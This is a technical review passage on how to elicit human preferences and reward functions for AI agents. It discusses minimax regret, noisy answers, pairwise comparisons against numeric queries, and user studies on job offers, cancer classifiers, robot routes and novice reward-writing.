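Regan and Boutilier treat each answer as a hard constraint, so the system permanently discards every reward function that contradicts it. Suppose the manager's true c is 10 and she mistakenly says it is above 30. The system takes c to be between 30 and 60, calculates a maximum regret of 0 for route B, and stops. In fact, the robot loses two minutes on every delivery.

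If the system kept narrowing the range for c, it would ask about 45, then 37.5, then 33.75. The manager would correctly say no each time, and the estimate would approach 30. None of these answers would contradict her earlier mistake, because every question is about a number inside the range that the mistake left. A method that asks only questions whose answers it can't already predict never gives the person a chance to contradict herself. A long run of identical answers suggests an earlier mistake, but she would give the same answers if c really were just above 30.

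Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 answers are all correct is 37%. Some mistakes would do no harm because they wouldn't change which policy is better, but the system couldn't identify those mistakes, so its guarantee would be much less reliable.

An "I'm not sure" option can also mislead the system. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating this answer as near-indifference, meaning that the true value is close to the number in the question. If the manager says she isn't sure whether c is above 30, the system might conclude that it is between 28 and 32. That is sensible if she has thought it through and finds the two routes about equally good. But she may not know how to convert a spill into an amount of time. Her answer would then contain less information about c than a yes or no, yet the system would narrow the range more.

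Regan and Boutilier point out another source of error, specific to agents that act over many steps. A reward should measure how good a state is in itself, but people may judge a state by what it leads to. Suppose the manager values a delivered drink at 10 points and says the robot reaching the office door is worth at least 5, because a delivery usually follows. The robot would then earn 5 points every time it reached the door, and might do better by going in and out than by delivering anything. They leave this problem unsolved. Asking for a yes or no instead of a number doesn't remove it, because the manager can misunderstand what she is valuing either way.

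### Allowing for mistakes

The standard way to handle these problems is to treat each answer as evidence that may be wrong. The system assigns a probability to each possible reward function. An answer raises the probability of the functions that fit it and lowers the probability of the rest, without eliminating them.

Suppose every value of c from 10 to 60 is equally likely at first, and 10% of the manager's answers are wrong. The probability that c is above 30 starts at 60%. If she says yes, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 93%. The expected loss in the last column is the average number of minutes per delivery she would lose by using route B instead of always choosing the better route.

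| Answers to "Is c above 30?" | Probability that c is above 30 | Expected loss on route B |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 0.40 |
| Yes | 93% | 0.07 |
| Yes, then yes again | 99% | 0.01 |
| Yes, then no | 60% | 0.40 |

Two contradictory answers cancel out here, while under hard constraints no value of c would fit both. Asking the same question twice also helps, because a second yes makes a mistake much less likely. But the system can no longer guarantee zero loss, and it needs a starting probability for each reward function and an estimate of how often people make mistakes, neither of which Regan and Boutilier's method requires.

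Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* models the whole conversation as a POMDP, a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state directly. The hidden state is the person's utility function, the actions include asking questions, and the answers are noisy evidence about it. The system can plan several questions ahead and work out when another one is no longer worth asking. This is difficult in practice because the possible utility functions and questions each form a continuum.

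In his later slides, Boutilier still gives several reasons to prefer minimax regret. Starting probabilities are often unavailable, the calculations can be easier, and the rule works well for choosing questions even when the probabilities are known. Regan and Boutilier consider handling noisy answers an important next step and suggest doing so within the regret method, either by loosening the constraints or by testing how much the result depends on individual answers.

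A noise model also assumes that mistakes are independent, which the earlier evidence contradicts. A manager with a true c of 25 who weighs a 10% spill risk as if it were 17% will choose route B every time. After two such answers, the model in the table assigns 99% probability to a false conclusion. Repeating the question can't reveal this kind of error and only increases the system's confidence, so the designer has to vary the spill risk instead. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* raises a related objection to the usual methods, which assume that people rank gambles by expected utility.

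### Comparisons and bound queries in simulation

Both kinds of question work with the regret method, so the designer can choose the one that people answer better. Braziunas and Boutilier compared the two in simulation for one-step decisions, such as choosing a rental car. Their generalized additive model assigns a value to each small group of features, rather than to each feature separately, and adds up these values. The groups may overlap. The model can represent someone who likes the Mediterranean only when staying in a hotel, as long as location and accommodation belong to the same group.

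Most of Braziunas and Boutilier's questions are local, so each concerns one group of features while related features stay at a standard level. In a local comparison, the person says which of two combinations they prefer. In a local bound query, they say whether a combination is better than a gamble between the best and worst combinations in the group. Braziunas and Boutilier cite market research suggesting that people can't meaningfully compare options with more than five or six features, so they ask few questions about whole outcomes and use those to put the groups on a common scale.

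| | Car rental | Apartment search |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 26 | 8 |
| Possible options | 61 billion | 186 |
| Groups of features | 13 | 5 |
| Unknown values | 378 | 156 |

The experiments compared six ways of choosing questions on 20 randomly generated users. For the rental car, every strategy except the one limited to local comparisons cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons were very effective for the first ten or so questions but less so after that. Only strategies that included gambles over whole outcomes reduced the regret to zero.

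Choices between complete scenarios don't share the weakness of local comparisons. If delay and spills are in separate groups, local comparisons can show only that the manager prefers five minutes to eight and a clean delivery to a spill, which the designer already knew. A choice between routes A and B makes the manager weigh delay against spills, so it reveals something about c. The comparison-only strategy was also handicapped because it asked a random question whenever its scoring rule yielded no comparison.

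Braziunas and Boutilier state that comparisons generally take users less effort and time than bound queries, and that people answer them more accurately. They offer no measurements, and their simulated users answered both kinds perfectly. If a comparison took a third as long as a bound query, the strategy that looked weaker per question might still save users time. They suggest lowering the scores of harder questions to account for the extra effort, but a designer would first need to know how much harder those questions are. They left experiments with people, including the effects of wording and question order, to future work.

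### Forty people looking for rental housing

In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation, with 40 people. UTPREF builds an incomplete generalized additive model from a user's answers and recommends a home by minimax regret. Braziunas and Boutilier wanted to know whether it found the best or nearly the best homes, whether people understood and accepted the minimax regret rule, and whether questions that strictly follow decision theory lead to more accurate results.

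Boutilier's 2009 slides summarize a user study with Braziunas, then under review, which is probably this one. According to the slides, people found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the interaction. The system reached nearly optimal choices with much less time and effort than people needed to search a small database themselves. This is better evidence than a simulation, because real users made mistakes and the recommendations were apparently still good.

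Boutilier reports that people accepted some types of question more readily than others, but he doesn't name the types or give any figures, such as response times or error rates, so his summary doesn't show whether comparisons are easier or more accurate than bound queries. He also doesn't say what standard he used for "near-optimal." If the standard were the utility model that the system built from the same answers, a wrong answer would distort both the recommendation and the test. Asking people to compare the recommended home with others would be a more independent check, though the recommendation might influence their answers.

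In theory, a question about one group of features is valid only if the person imagines the related features at their standard levels, but including this condition makes the question longer and harder to follow. Boutilier doesn't consider purely additive models realistic, but he concludes that the machinery needed to ask about groups of features correctly is "overkill". A designer may get better results from a slightly incorrect question that people understand than from a correct one that confuses them.

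In the same slides, Boutilier lists weaknesses of standard questions that remain even when the questions are well chosen. Such questions give people no chance to explore or construct their preferences, are open to biases such as framing and anchoring, and confine people to a fixed list of features. Two car buyers may both care about safety, for example, but one may mean airbags and crash ratings while the other means good brakes and tyres.

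Housing is also an easy test because a student who gets a poor recommendation can look at the rent and location and reject it. An office manager, by contrast, may never notice that her wrong answer loses her half a minute on every delivery.

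## Comparing whole outcomes: job offers, classifier errors and robot routes

Braziunas and Boutilier's simulated users compared options without making mistakes. Four other studies asked real people to compare complete outcomes, such as job offers or robot routes.

### Job offers in pairs, rankings and clusters

Zintgraf and colleagues had 50 online workers look for the best of 50 invented job offers. The offers differed in salary, length of probation and the number of days per week the employee could work from home. Each worker answered three kinds of question, in random order, for one minute each:

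- Pairs: compare the best offer so far with a new one.
- Ranking: insert each new offer into a sorted list of all the earlier ones.
- Clusters: pick the single best offer and sort the rest into good and bad.

After each answer, the software updated its estimate of the worker's preferences and added the offer it expected to improve most on the best one so far.

The software can learn more from a ranking than from pairwise choices. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, C, which takes 6.5 minutes and has a 2% chance of a spill. If the software shows the office manager A against C and then C against B, she picks C both times, which puts c between 18.75 and 75, but she never compares A with B. In a ranking, she would also place B above A, which raises the lower limit to 30. That wouldn't change what the robot does while route C is open, because C is the best of the three anywhere in the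 wider range, but it would help the robot choose between A and B if someone closed C.

In Zintgraf and colleagues' simulations, ranking generally led to better options than pairwise comparison did for the same number of questions. But their simulated user judged every item on the list again whenever a new one was added, which gave the software many repeat judgments without extra questions. A real person would probably keep most of the existing order.

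The real workers answered about 15 pairs in a minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or cluster questions, and all three formats led to offers of similar quality. Most workers found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more complained about ranking. They felt best understood when answering pairs, but most often chose ranking as the tool they would want for a real decision. The researchers suspect that people liked seeing earlier offers and having more control. The researchers had expected the cluster format to be the easiest and most popular, but it came last.

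The researchers wrote a formula for the value of a job, described it to the workers in simple words as one person's preferences, and asked them to answer as that person would. This gave the researchers a true reward function to check the results against, which studies of real preferences lack. But it only tests whether people can apply preferences described to them. A worker who reads that salary matters most doesn't have to work out how much salary they would give up for a day at home.

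The study also can't show that choices are better than numbers, because none of the workers rated an offer or stated a weight. Zintgraf and colleagues call numbers an unnatural and error-prone way to express preferences, but they cite other work for this. They could have added a fourth minute in which workers rated offers from 0 to 10, and used the same formula to check the ratings. They also decided against asking how strongly people preferred one option to another. In their view, preferences are orderings by nature, and putting their strength on a scale risks misrepresenting them.

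### Traffic lights in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues then tried the tool on a real decision. Traffic engineers in Amsterdam had simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 signal settings. The 11 objectives measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of road user. The researchers removed every setting that was no better than another on any objective and worse on at least one, which left 75. Two experts from the city both compared settings in pairs and ranked them, and stopped when they were satisfied.

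| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Pairs | 22 questions in 4:06 minutes | 20 questions in 2:37 minutes |
| Ranking | 8 questions in 1:43 minutes | 12 questions in 6:14 minutes |

Both experts preferred ranking. It took them fewer questions but not reliably less time, since each spent longer on whichever format came first. They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different settings when comparing pairs, so at least one of them must have ended up with a different setting in each format. The researchers didn't know what either expert really wanted, so they couldn't tell which format had led to the better choice.

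The experts took only about 8 to 11 seconds per pair. If the screen showed all 11 results for both settings, they could hardly have weighed all 22 figures in that time. They probably relied on a few that they considered important or that stood out.

### Magazine covers and radiation doses

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, found less enthusiasm for rankings. They asked 21 online workers to choose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour to suit an assigned editorial goal. On five-point scales, the workers rated giving full rankings as less effort than comparing pairs (2.25 against 2.75), but a poorer way to express what they wanted (2.58 against 3.20).

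Another format let the workers set numerical targets and strict limits for realism and vividness. They found that it took the most effort (3.75) and was the most expressive (4.25). After two rounds, they had also seen better covers with this format than with pairs or full rankings, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05 for each comparison).

Chen and colleagues also had one expert plan radiation treatment for three past cervical cancer patients, with half an hour for each plan. The expert had to balance the dose to the tumour against the doses to five healthy areas. On a scale where the plan doctors had approved scores 1, the expert's plans averaged 1.11 with targets and limits, and between 0.80 and 0.82 with pairs and rankings.

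This result counts against the idea that choices always work better than numbers, but it comes from a single person. The format with targets and limits also used its own method for picking which plans to show, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference. The score gave all six objectives equal weight, though the expert may not have valued them equally. The numbers in this study were also easier to supply than a value for c, because people who plan radiation treatment work with dose limits, while few office managers have had to decide how many minutes avoiding a spill is worth.

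### Missed cancers and false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients with and without cancer. Here is an invented confusion matrix, the table of its right and wrong decisions, for 100 patients:

| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Has cancer (35 patients) | 30 | 5 |
| Doesn't have cancer (65 patients) | 6 | 59 |

This classifier misses five cancers and raises six false alarms. It estimates each patient's probability of cancer and labels the patient high risk if that probability reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, it would miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. That number plays the same role as c does for the robot.

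*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* scores a classifier with a weight a between 0 and 1:

score = a × (healthy patients cleared) + (1 − a) × (cancers found)

One missed cancer is then as bad as (1 − a)/a false alarms. The best threshold is a, because labelling a patient whose probability of cancer is p as high risk gains (1 − a)p and loses a(1 − p) on average, and these are equal when p = a. To find a person's weight, the researchers showed two confusion matrices side by side and asked which system the person would want their doctor to use. Each round of up to three questions halved the range of possible weights, and they stopped after five rounds. They then asked 15 more questions to test whether the weight predicted the person's choices.

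*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes the same study more fully. The ten participants were hardly typical non-experts, since they were 25 to 28 years old, had all at least started graduate school, and had some experience of machine learning or biomedical research.

| Participants | Weight a | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer | Choices predicted correctly |
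|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 3 | 0.141 | 6 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% |

The figures in the third column are less exact than they look, because the final range for a was about 0.03 wide. A weight of 0.141 could mean anywhere from 5.4 to 7 false alarms, and a weight of 0.031 could mean anywhere from 20 to 63.

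On average, the weights predicted 91% of the choices. The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline, but we can estimate one from how they chose the test questions. They drew the matrices at random from a circle around the middle of the possible range. If the draws favoured no direction, one system was better on both kinds of error in about half of the pairs, and any sensible weights would predict those choices.

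Suppose a participant's true weight is 0.141 and every answer they give matches it. A rule that treats both errors as equally bad would predict about 80% of their choices. A rule that counts only missed cancers would predict about 95%, which means it would get less than one question in 15 wrong. So the test can't distinguish someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as six false alarms from someone who ignores false alarms.

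The questions used to find the weights were more demanding, because fewer missed cancers always came with more false alarms. A participant who looked only at missed cancers should have had a weight of about 0.016. None did, but the two at 0.031 came close. Rounding could explain the small difference. The software rounded the matrices to whole patients out of 100, so some pairs looked identical or differed in only one kind of error.

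Although participants found comparing easier than putting numbers on the errors, the researchers never checked whether a rough guess such as "ten times worse" would have predicted the 15 choices just as well.

### Which way to read a probability

The participants had trouble with some of the practice questions, which asked how likely a new patient with cancer was to be labelled low risk. In the example above, that probability is 5 out of 35, or 14%. It is easy to confuse with the probability that a patient labelled low risk has cancer, which is 5 out of 64, or 8%. Hiranandani suspects that the flow chart added to the confusion, because it branched from the labels to the patients' actual condition, while the questions started from the condition.

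*Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users* (2014) also reports that reading confusion matrices both by row and by column is tedious and leads to mistakes. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what confused them, then tested four new designs on 483 people. The designs that made the reading direction clear improved understanding most.

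A well-designed comparison can avoid this problem. If the results for both systems cover the same 100 patients, 35 of whom have cancer, a person can compare five missed cancers with three without working out any percentages. Some participants did something like this after a few rounds, looking only at the missed cancers and false alarms.

### Robot routes from four kinds of question

Chen and Parker (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, collected weights in several ways from the same people. They showed 100 online workers a grid map on which a robot had to reach a destination, keeping its route short and safe while collecting packages. The workers expressed their preferences among these three goals in four ways:

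- dividing 100% among the goals
- rating each goal's importance
- comparing the names of the goals in pairs
- comparing drawn routes in pairs, where each route was the best possible for one goal

The percentages were already weights that add up to 1, but the researchers needed a formula to turn the choices between pairs of routes into weights. With three goals there are only three pairs, and three choices can at most rank the goals, so the formula rather than the person determines how far apart the weights are.

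Chen and Parker expected the four methods to disagree, so they used the lowest and highest weight for each goal as limits. In one of their examples, a search-and-rescue robot can take a route of six blocks that passes one fire zone or a route of eight blocks that passes none, allowing for its occasional failures to move. The safer route is better only if risk has at least twice the weight of distance. If the weight on risk could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, with the rest on distance, either route could be right, and the robot may take either one.

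In this example, the formula can also misrepresent what a person wants. Someone who gives distance and risk 50% each may just mean that both matter. With those weights, the formula counts passing a fire zone as no worse than travelling one extra block, so the robot goes past the fire to save two blocks. As with ratings of salary and holidays, the question doesn't specify the amounts being compared.

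To check the results, the researchers showed each worker two routes on each of three maps. One fitted the worker's weights and the other was an arbitrary route that didn't, but the workers were told that both came from their preferences. The workers chose the route that fitted their weights 63% of the time (71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps), and also rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. Guessing would give 50%, so the weights contained some information about what people wanted. But people would also reach 63% if they recognized the better route in about a quarter of cases and guessed in the rest.

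The study doesn't show which of the four methods worked best. The researchers could have tested this by planning a separate route from each method's weights and letting the workers choose among them. Instead they merged the answers, so a method that produced misleading answers only made the limits wider. They also don't report which of the three percentages is for the map people saw while answering the questions. If it was the 71%, the weights may have worked less well on new maps.

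The workers also compared a single route with a plan that left some turns open. They found the open plan more informative 71% of the time but liked it no better overall.

### What makes a scenario concrete

All four studies showed people complete outcomes, but it isn't obvious what a complete outcome is when an agent acts under uncertainty. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, point out that people can make little sense of a comparison between two single steps of a journey. Comparing one journey from each policy isn't enough either, because one policy may produce some good journeys and some bad ones while another always produces mediocre ones.

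Their solution is to show a few possible journeys, each with its probability. They prove that the number of journeys needed for any policy is at most the number of features plus one. For the robot's route A, two are enough: a clean trip (90% probability) and a trip with a spill (10%).

This brings back the probabilities that concrete scenarios were supposed to remove. In Shao and colleagues' example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving is faster on average, at 54 minutes. Someone with a flight to catch might sensibly take the subway, but the algorithm assumes that people care only about averages, so it would have to attribute the choice to something else, such as a dislike of traffic. The paper is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show how people would handle such questions.

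A scenario is also easier to take seriously if it could really happen. Zintgraf and colleagues show only achievable options, because unachievable ones might bias people, raise false hopes and waste their time. The cancer study likewise used only error counts that a classifier could produce. This restriction limits what a designer can learn, but if two values of c rank every achievable pair of routes the same way, the robot can treat them alike until the routes change.

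The number of features also matters. The job offers had three, the classifiers had two kinds of error and the grid map had three goals, all well within the limit of five or six that Braziunas and Boutilier took from market research. The traffic settings were complete and achievable, but they had 11 features, and it's doubtful whether anyone could picture them.

Pictures can replace some of the numbers. Participants in the cancer study saw each classifier as both a flow chart and a bar chart, and after a few rounds they tended to use only the flow chart. But pictures don't show small differences well. Hiranandani suggests counting errors out of 10,000 or more patients instead of 100 so that close pairs don't look identical, but that many patients are harder to imagine. Similarly, a map shows the length of a route at a glance but not a 2% chance of a spill.

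### What concreteness costs

A designer who asks people to choose between concrete scenarios has to assume that their preferences also apply elsewhere. One participant in the cancer study tried to keep missed cancers low except when there were very many false alarms, so they may not have had a fixed exchange rate between the two errors. A weight calculated from their answers describes their choices in a group where about a third of patients have cancer. In a screening programme where 1% do, most systems would produce far more false alarms for each cancer they find, and the participant might choose differently.

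Scenarios also leave out details. When Hiranandani asked what would have made the choices easier, some participants wanted to know the stage of the cancer, because their preferences depended on it. Others wanted to know the financial cost and emotional effects of a false alarm, or the side effects of treatment. People have to fill in missing details themselves. The office manager may picture coffee on a carpet, which she considers as bad as a 60-minute delay, and tell the robot to take route B. If the robot mostly carries water over a tiled floor, where a spill is only as bad as a ten-minute delay, she loses two minutes on every such delivery.

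Realistic scenarios can have the opposite problem and include features that the designer didn't intend to test. If the manager sees the routes on a floor plan, she may reject route A because it passes a meeting room. The designer's model includes only minutes and spills, so the designer would attribute her choice to spills and infer that c is above 30. People who form their preferences while answering may be especially influenced by such features, since they are likely to use whatever stands out in the picture.

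Asking for numbers can also miss features, because "how many minutes of delay are as bad as a spill?" doesn't mention coffee or water either. With either format, a designer can show a few practice scenarios and ask what else the person would like to know before asking the real questions. But each new feature makes the questionnaire longer. If coffee and water need separate values of c, the designer has to find two numbers, and at seven comparisons each, that takes 14 of the roughly 16 careful answers that the travel surveys suggest people can give.

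## Novices who write reward numbers themselves

If the office manager could write down how bad each kind of spill is, the designer would need two answers instead of 14. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether non-experts can write numbers that make an agent behave as it should. It compared reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the agent finishes, such as "the suitcase is in the storeroom".

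### Filling in a table of points

The researchers recruited 15 people online for the main task. Ten had never taken an AI course, though three of the 15 called themselves advanced or expert in the subject. Each person worked on three settings: a robot that carries a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Each setting had six or seven true-or-false facts and four or five actions, one of which ended the task.

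Participants watched a video of the desired behaviour, then wrote a goal list and a reward function that would produce it. They wrote the reward function as a table of points. For the robot that carries drinks, such a table might look like this:

| Fact | Move | Pick the drink up | Put the drink down | End the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the drink | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot is in the office | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
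| The drink is on the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each cell holds the number of points the robot earns for taking one action while one fact is true. When several facts are true, the robot earns the points for all of them. In this invented example, putting the drink down in the office earns 30 points, 10 because the robot was holding the drink and 20 because it was in the office. Ending the task with the drink on the desk earns another 50.

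The researchers checked each table using value iteration, an algorithm that finds the behaviour with the highest total reward by repeatedly recalculating how good each state is. They counted the table as correct if that behaviour matched the video. They compared each goal list with the correct one and accepted unnecessary facts that were true at the end.

A table can pass this test without precise numbers. Rani and colleagues point out that anyone with a correct goal list can turn it into a reward function by giving points for ending the task when everything on the list is true, and nothing for anything else. Because later rewards count for less, the robot finishes as quickly as it can. If the goal is a single fact, 5 points and 5,000 points produce the same behaviour. The manager has to choose c more carefully, because the robot's route depends on whether c is above or below 30.

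### Goals against rewards

Rani and colleagues expected people to do better with goals, but in the main task they did much worse.

| Task | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 15 | 18% (8 of 45) | 47% (21 of 45) |
| Videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 73% (11 of 15) | 67% (10 of 15) |
| Points for facts only, suitcase setting | 15 | 67% (10 of 15) | 67% (10 of 15) |
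| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% (42 of 45) | 91% (41 of 45) |

The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. If the robot picks up a suitcase and puts it down somewhere else, "the robot is holding the suitcase" is false at the end, so a goal that lists both that fact and the suitcase's final location is impossible to reach. The same mistake does less harm in a reward table, because a few points for holding the suitcase needn't stop the robot from finishing. The gap between 18% and 47% therefore reflects how people understood the word "goal" more than their skill with numbers.

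In a follow-up, the researchers changed the videos to show when a fact became false. Success with goals rose to 73%, but success with rewards rose too. Only five people took part, so the improvement could be due to the new videos or to these five being better at the task.

In another follow-up, participants gave points to facts alone instead of to pairs of facts and actions. People wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67%) than with them (47%), although Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions had made rewards easier to write. The follow-up used only the suitcase setting, which may have been easier than the other two, so the comparison doesn't settle whether actions help.

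A separate group of 15 people instead predicted behaviour from a correct goal list or reward table by picking the matching video from three options. They were right more than 90% of the time with both formats, compared with 33% for guessing. It is easier to recognize what a good reward function does than to write one.

In the main task, people took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward function and 82 seconds to write a goal list. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 13 of the 15 found goals easier. They also seem to have believed that they did better with goals, since they rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards, but they were wrong far more often with goals.

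### Whether novices are "equally capable" with rewards

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are "equally capable" of using reward functions and goals, but someone who wants a working robot also needs to know how often each format succeeds. In the main task, 24 of the 45 reward functions were wrong. By the researchers' formal definition, a reward function is correct even if other behaviours score as well as the desired one, so one full of zeros is correct. Four of the 21 correct reward functions allowed such ties, so a robot might not have done what the video showed. Only 17 of the 45 (38%) gave the desired behaviour a higher score than every other behaviour.

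The samples are also too small to establish equality. With 15 answers per format, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The main task had 45 answers per format, but each person gave three of them, and people who misunderstood the table once probably misunderstood it again.

The tasks also left out much of what makes reward numbers hard to supply. The outcome of every action was certain, so nobody had to weigh a 10% risk. The videos showed participants what the robot should do, so they only had to translate a known behaviour into points. The manager first has to work out how many minutes of delay a spill is worth to her. The people who filled in costs for the road-safety programmes struggled with that kind of judgement, and being able to translate behaviour into points doesn't show that someone can make it.

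For the same reason, a designer can't use the study to decide whether to ask for numbers or choices. No group answered comparison queries. Adding such a group to this design would have shown little, because someone who has just watched the right video can pick it out without thinking about values. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not hold in larger or less predictable settings.

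### Programming a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study in which some tasks involved uncertainty. They analysed the work of 409 people, of whom 34% had some programming experience and 8% had some experience of reinforcement learning. Each person used one of four interfaces to program a simulated household robot for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to a person who could be in any room. When a task had random starting conditions, the researchers ran each program five times and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

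| Interface | What the person specifies | Correct programs | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Steps in order | 72% | 68 |
| Trigger-action | If-then rules | 68% | 69 |
| Goals only | Goals and their priorities | 60% | 62 |
| Full specification | Goals and their priorities, plus the relevant states and actions | 51% | 54 |

People did significantly worse with the full specification than with any other interface. About half of those who got it wrong had left out states or actions that the robot needed. The goals-only version prevents this mistake by including all states and actions automatically. People did better with it than with if-then rules when there were many possible arrangements, such as when a toy could be in any room, because they didn't have to write a rule for each one. Overall, though, they did worse with it than with step-by-step instructions.

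Among people with wrong programs, 34% in the goals-only version and 38% in the full version had made the same mistake as in the suitcase videos, listing a goal for every step instead of describing the end result. Participants could watch the simulated robot carry out their program before submitting it, so seeing the behaviour didn't reliably lead them to fix the mistake. A program that worked from one starting position could also fail from another.

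Other people made mistakes because they didn't account for how the robot perceived its surroundings. It could sense only the room it was in, and it kept no memory of what it had seen. To detect that it had cleared all the toys from the kitchen, it had to be in the kitchen and see none there. Someone who pictures the whole house from above is unlikely to think of that. In each version, about a fifth of the people with wrong programs had written a goal that made no sense from the robot's position.

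*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a general account of this kind of failure. A person writes a reward function by imagining what the agent will do with it. The function can be wrong because the person has false beliefs about the agent or can't work out which behaviour earns the most reward. In the paper's example, a supervisor confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. She knows which outcome she wants, but she rewards the agent for pressing the wrong switch. No reward function can both look right to her and send the agent to safety. Asking her to choose between the two outcomes would avoid this mistake, because she wouldn't need to know how the switches work.

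Ayalew and colleagues worried that reward numbers would overwhelm participants, so they had them mark each goal as high, medium or low priority, and the software turned these labels into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. That may be enough for a household robot with one main goal and a few minor ones. But suppose the designer of the drinks robot used the same scale, and the manager gave high priority to avoiding a spill and low priority to saving a minute. The software would set c to 5 and send the robot down route A. The manager can't express her true value of 40 on this scale, because the designer has already chosen the number for each label.

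### What trained people get wrong

Even trained people don't usually derive their reward numbers from a clear idea of how much each outcome is worth. Knox and colleagues heard from eight of the teams that wrote the self-driving reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people write reward numbers. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and most were doctoral students. They had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as little time hungry as possible.

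Participants had to supply four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available learning algorithm could have learned from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

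The main cause was that people judged each state on its own. Most (83%) talked about how good or bad it was to be in a given state, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave these values:

| State | Points |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

These numbers aren't unreasonable as a description of the agent's comfort, but they make the best policy to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.3 points on about nine steps in ten and loses 1 point on the other, an average gain of about 0.17 per step. If it walks to distant food, it risks a long walk back at a loss of 1 point per step.

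The invented table for the drinks robot has the same flaw. If rewards lose 5% of their value with each step, putting the drink down in the office and then ending the task is worth 77.5 points, while putting it down and picking it up again forever is worth about 308. Rani and colleagues' participants couldn't make this mistake, because agents in their settings couldn't get stuck in loops. The food-and-water task, with its four numbers, had no such safeguard, so the two results of 47% don't show that novices are as good as doctoral students.

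Trial and error also produced reward numbers that depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to test every reward function that participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a version that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected version scored about 138,000 and their submitted version scored about 1,000.

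This test is somewhat harsh. Participants had a cash incentive to get the best result with an algorithm they chose, and each extra version they tried was another chance to beat their final choice. But the researchers found a similar pattern without human participants. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from them, and changing only the discount rate changed the ranking almost completely. A designer who adjusts c until the robot behaves well may therefore end up with a number that suits the learning algorithm but is weak evidence of what the manager values.

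Practitioners also have trouble judging reward functions written by someone else. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task and asked which one fitted an expert's ranking of 12 examples of behaviour. The practitioners picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Success rose to at least 93% when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking. Without ties, this score is the number of pairs of examples ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by all pairs, so agreement on five pairs out of six gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. But the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the same performance measure they used to judge the agents, so the score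 nearly revealed which function was better.

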